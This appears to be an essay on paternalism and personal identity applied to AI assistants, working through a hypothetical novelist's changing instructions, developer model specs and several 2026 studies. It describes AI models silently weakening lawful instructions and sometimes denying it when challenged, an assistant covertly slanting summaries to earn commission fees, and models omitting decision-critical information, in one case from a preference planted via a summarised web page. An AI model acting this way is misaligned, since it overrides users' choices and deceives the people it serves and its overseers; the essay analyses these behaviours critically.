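*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* criticizes Cholbi's ranking. Van Oosterum compares a drinker's later self to a third party to argue that even interference with recognition need not be wrong.

The comparison supports this conclusion less than it seems to. If a man might hit a cyclist, a real third party, by driving home drunk, we would take away his keys. But hardly anyone would think it right to control his friendships and television for years so that he never learned that people enjoy alcohol. Protecting others can justify interfering with what someone does, but interfering with recognition still needs a stronger justification, as Cholbi's ranking implies. So even if Helen at seventy were a different person from Helen at thirty, an assistant would not be free to hide things from the younger Helen for the older one's sake.

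Van Oosterum also imagines giving a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion that he does not need to stay alive. One hypnotist could block every thought he has about transfusions, and another could paralyse him to stop him getting away. Paralysing him seems at least as bad, although it interferes only with satisfaction. Cholbi can accept this because his ranking covers only the part of the wrong that comes from paternalism. He says that tying a woman to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse overall than lying to her about how it tastes. Similarly, paralysing the man to give him blood is an assault, which is a further wrong besides the insult to his judgement.

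Van Oosterum's more modest proposal, that weak connectedness only weakens the reason against interfering, would rarely give an assistant much more freedom to interfere. Most of what people ask assistants to do will affect them within weeks or months, when they will still have nearly all their present memories, habits and aims. The proposal would make a difference if Helen at thirty asked her assistant to cash in a pension, supposing the law allowed it. On Cholbi's view, the assistant should show her what she would have to live on at seventy and then, if she still wants to go ahead, fill in the form. Van Oosterum could more easily justify a refusal, but would still need to show that her old age was distant enough and the harm serious enough.

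### Why a Reductionist might also defer

When Parfit defended coercion, he did not reject two objections to it: that people learn from their own mistakes, and that outsiders are worse placed to recognise a mistake. Someone who accepts his view of persons could decide that these objections are reason enough for an assistant to defer.

Recent research on how assistants use stored information gives some support to the point about outsiders. In a case from *TRACE* (2026), which tests a system for keeping AI agents' memories up to date, a user at first prefers predictable outings but later describes wandering through unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. A cousin then proposes a six-hour guided tour with a minute-by-minute schedule, and the user asks whether to buy the tickets. The system has both facts on record but has not marked the old preference as out of date, and its answer still relies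 on that preference. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which an agent treats a remembered preference as the user's default goal when it is only one piece of context.

*Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews in which users of AI companions noticed this. One had moved a role-play forward by about two years, during which a character's grades improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. Another complained that the companion still described them as guarded, however openly they talked to it. These few experiences and the single case from *TRACE* don't show how often assistants get people wrong, but they do show that an assistant can have all the relevant facts and still act for the person as they used to be.

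Acting on an old preference can also prevent anyone from discovering that it is outdated. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) points out that a system that keeps offering the same few things collects evidence about them but learns little about the alternatives. If an assistant turns down every commission, neither it nor the novelist will have evidence of whether accepting one would have done her good.

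The strength of such reasons depends on how accurate the assistant's predictions are, as some invented figures show. Suppose a commission will either take up writing time that the novelist will regret losing and values at £2,000, or leave her £5,000 better off. Her assistant predicts regret, and predictions like this are right 70 percent of the time. If it overrules her, the expected result is 0.7 × £2,000 − 0.3 × £5,000, a loss of £100. A Reductionist who looked only at results would want it to defer. But if its predictions were right 80 percent of the time, overruling her would bring an expected gain of £600.

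The Reductionist can also cite the value of learning and people's resentment at being managed as reasons for deference, but the benefits of better predictions could outweigh these too. Cholbi's reason for deference does not weaken as assistants improve, because it never depended on their ignorance. So although the two grounds for deference support much the same behaviour from a clumsy assistant, they could support very different behaviour from a very good one. This difference isn't evidence that Cholbi is right.

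### A novelist changes her instructions

In January a hypothetical novelist, Nora, tells her assistant to decline all commissions until December so that she can finish a book. In June a magazine asks her to write an essay and wants an answer by Friday, and she tells the assistant to accept. Parfit, Korsgaard, Bratman and Schechtman did not discuss this case, so the verdicts below are inferences from what they said about other cases.

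Suppose first that Nora has reconsidered. Her boiler has broken, the draft is ahead of schedule, and she mentions both when she gives the new instruction. All four views then support accepting it. For Parfit, Nora loses too little connectedness in six months for there to be another self for the assistant to protect. She can countermand her own order, just as his general could countermand his order to attack. For Korsgaard, Nora held her January principle provisionally and has now found a reason to make an exception. For Bratman, she has learned something that makes the plan worth reconsidering. For Schechtman, the wish for money now and the wish for a finished book both belong to Nora, and the longer-term wish need not always prevail.

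Bratman and Korsgaard would differ slightly if Nora had changed her mind for no new reason. Bratman would say that she governs her life over time less fully than if she had stuck to the plan, and Korsgaard might ask whether she had really decided anything in January. But Nora could make these criticisms of herself, and neither philosopher's standard for planning well gives someone else the job of enforcing it.

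Accepting this commission does not cancel the rest of the plan. *Human-Oriented World Model* distinguishes between correcting a fact and adopting a new goal. A new goal changes the reasons for the present decision, but it does not invalidate the preference stated earlier. So the assistant should accept the essay and, unless Nora says otherwise, continue to decline whatever arrives next week.

### If she has forgotten

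Suppose Nora writes only "Sounds fun, say yes", and earlier in the day she asked why offers had dried up this year. She seems to have forgotten the plan. Bratman's account fits this version best. A plan saves a person from deciding afresh each time, but only if she remembers it when she needs it. Nora has not reconsidered her plan, because she doesn't know there is anything to reconsider. Korsgaard would add that Nora's January reasons still count as reasons for her in June, so she needs to be reminded of them before she can decide as one agent.

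Parfit would give the lost memory no special importance, since it is one of thousands of psychological connections. He could still recommend a reminder for the ordinary reason that people choose better when they know the relevant facts.

Schechtman's point that Leonard's tattoo gives him a reason and not an order suggests that the assistant should remind Nora why she gave her January instruction. It could say, "You wanted to finish the book by December, and said that short pieces kept breaking your concentration," which gives her something to weigh. "You told me to decline everything" would only repeat the order. If she answers that she would like to do the essay anyway, she has made the later decision with the earlier one in mind, and the assistant should accept.

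If the assistant can't reach Nora before Friday, the best course is to ask the magazine for another day. If the magazine refuses, the assistant should probably follow the instruction it has, since Nora can withdraw from an essay with an apology but may not be able to recover a lapsed offer. If accepting were harder to undo than letting the offer lapse, waiting would be more reasonable.

### If the assistant changed her mind

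In the last version, the company that runs the assistant earns a fee on every commission. All spring, the assistant has been slipping worries about money into Nora's daily summaries and leaving out her editor's praise for the new chapters. Nobody explicitly told it to do this, but its training rewarded it for commissions. Nora doesn't know this is happening. She clearly remembers her January plan, but by June she sincerely thinks she cannot afford to keep to it.

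For Korsgaard, this change is much more like the surgeon's work than Nora's own. Cholbi would say that the assistant has interfered with Nora's power to weigh her options, but for the company's benefit, so the wrong is manipulation rather than paternalism. Parfit has less to say about whose change it is, but he can still object that she is acting on a false picture of her finances and may be worse off as a result. The June instruction also poses a problem for Bratman's account. By her own standards, Nora has a new reason to reopen the plan, but the assistant manufactured it. Schechtman's Leonard deceives himself to keep his own project going, whereas the assistant has replaced Nora's project with someone else's.

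Accepting the commission would complete the manipulation, but refusing it without explanation would make a second decision for Nora. She needs to know what the assistant did, including the praise it left out, and then have a chance to decide again. If she still wants the essay then, judging by standards she had before the spring, the decision is hers.

An assistant that covertly steers people is unlikely to report it. Nora can't be expected to notice it either, since most of the analysts in the coin-flip trial did not mention their agent's influence. So the company has a duty to look for such steering, as do outsiders whose income does not depend on the fee.

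### Reminding, asking, delaying and refusing

An assistant has several options between obeying Nora at once and overruling her, and some put more pressure on her judgement than others. A reminder gives her information and leaves the choice to her. It stops being respectful when the assistant nags her or mentions only the plans that favour one answer. If Nora also once said that she was lonely and missed working with editors, the reminder should include that.

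Asking Nora "Do you want to make an exception?" is reasonable when she seems to have forgotten, but less so when she has just explained about the boiler, since it then suggests that her explanation was not good enough. *Human-Oriented World Model* notes that requests for clarification require effort from people and change the interaction. An assistant that checked every instruction against every past remark would be exhausting, and Nora would soon start clicking "yes" without reading. It makes sense to save questions for cases where a conflict is clear and a mistake would be serious.

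Delay interferes with satisfaction, in Cholbi's sense, because Nora has chosen and the assistant is holding up the result. An hour may do no harm, but a delay until Saturday would be a refusal, because the offer expires on Friday. Nora might have authorised a pause in January by saying, "If I change my mind, make me wait a day." Cholbi holds that consent removes the charge of paternalism, and he mentions Ulysses contracts, in which psychiatric patients agree in advance that doctors may treat them by force while they are incompetent. Nora is competent in June, so her January consent cannot settle the matter in the same way. A day's wait is still easy to defend, because she chose it, knows about it and makes the final decision herself.

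Refusing takes the most control from Nora, but how much depends on whether the reply can be sent without the assistant. If she can write to the magazine herself, a refusal only takes five minutes of her time, but it stops her if the assistant controls the only account through which the magazine accepts replies. A person might want to be stopped, as a smoker might want a friend to keep the cigarettes. It is best for the assistant to ask in January whether she is setting a default she may change or a lock she wants enforced even if she changes her mind. Without a clear request for a lock, it should assume a default, because people don't mean to be bound by most of the instructions they give.

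Human assistants may sometimes refuse to take part in something they think foolish without being accused of tyranny, and an employer who dislikes this can find another assistant with different views. But the same AI model may serve millions of people, and it will refuse all of them in the same way. Its developer's decision about when it should refuse is therefore more like a public policy than one employee's scruple, and Mill's worries about power over competent adults apply to it more directly.

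### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI announced a revision of its document on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company now bases the document on five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

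*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), contains the most relevant passage. OpenAI says a model should not follow instructions only literally or aim at the user's immediate approval, because it will then fail her in cases she did not foresee. Nor should it privately work out what she "really" wants, because that puts its own judgement in place of hers, which OpenAI says risks "paternalism or worse". The model should consider how she might respond to information she lacks or to a chance to think again. If she is about to send an angry email that she may regret, it can raise this with her. But it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made.

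This passage is very close to Korsgaard's distinction between the two standpoints. A forecast that Nora will regret the essay, however accurate, belongs to the theoretical standpoint, and someone still has to decide what to do about it. The passage is also a reply to the designers who want to act for the extended agent. They may well be right about which choice fits Nora's deeper commitments, and OpenAI would let the model tell her so, but she still makes the decision.

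Anthropic puts more weight on wellbeing than OpenAI does. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Anthropic's model Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it may say so but should then try to fix it her way. When a legal activity is dangerous only to the user, Claude should generally lean towards respecting her autonomy. Anthropic also accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Applying that test means predicting what someone would endorse, and OpenAI urges caution about such predictions. The two companies differ less than this suggests, because Anthropic uses the test to decide what kind of help is good for people, not to let Claude overrule them.

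Under an Anthropic rule that Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not helping. It need not give its reasons, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. By this standard, an assistant that disapproved of Nora's essay could decline to write the acceptance, but it could not send a lukewarm one in the hope that the magazine would lose interest.

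Neither company discusses Nora's case, but some of their rules are relevant to her earlier instruction. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later message from a user replaced an earlier one that it contradicted, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The January instruction would probably reach the assistant in June as a stored memory. Mowshowitz describes new guidance that models should use such context to adjust their answers without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. The assistant should therefore follow Nora's June instruction and treat January's as evidence about what she may want to hear first. Anthropic's rules seem to lead to the same result. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases; the version in which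 Nora has half forgotten her plan would be more useful than most of them.

### What the models do

These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) measured how often AI models fail to respect authority by weakening or altering instructions without saying so. He gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 made such changes in 42.8 percent of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 percent. The other 13 models averaged 5.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had the highest rate among them, at 13.8 percent. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude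 models' changes, the model admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. In a fifth, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

Not all of this is paternalism. If a model softens a harsh staff policy to protect employees rather than the manager who asked for it, the case for deferring to the manager is weaker. But making the change silently is hard to defend on any of the views considered here. Someone who mistakes an altered contract for the one she ordered cannot accept the change, reject it or learn from it. Silent changes also plainly break Anthropic's rule about objecting openly.

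An assistant can take a decision away from its user without disagreeing with her. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests how models answer when their memory includes a note that the user prefers short, simple answers. Twenty of its scenarios involve choices that depend on the user's values, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. The researchers counted answers that left out something critical to the decision without telling her, and answers that picked an option without explaining the trade-off. When the memory held only neutral notes, models picked for the user in at most 3 percent of answers. The researchers found that stored preferences for brevity could lead models to leave out information the user needed without telling her.

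In one condition, the researchers planted the preference in a web page that the user had only asked the model to summarise, and the model could save it to its notes. But even a preference she stated herself would not justify the omission. Someone who asks for short answers in January is making a decision about style and has not agreed to know less when she chooses her insurance in June. On Cholbi's ranking, the omission interferes with the most basic power, because she cannot consider an option that the answer leaves out. No one intended this, and a user who was happy with her short answers would have no reason to complain.
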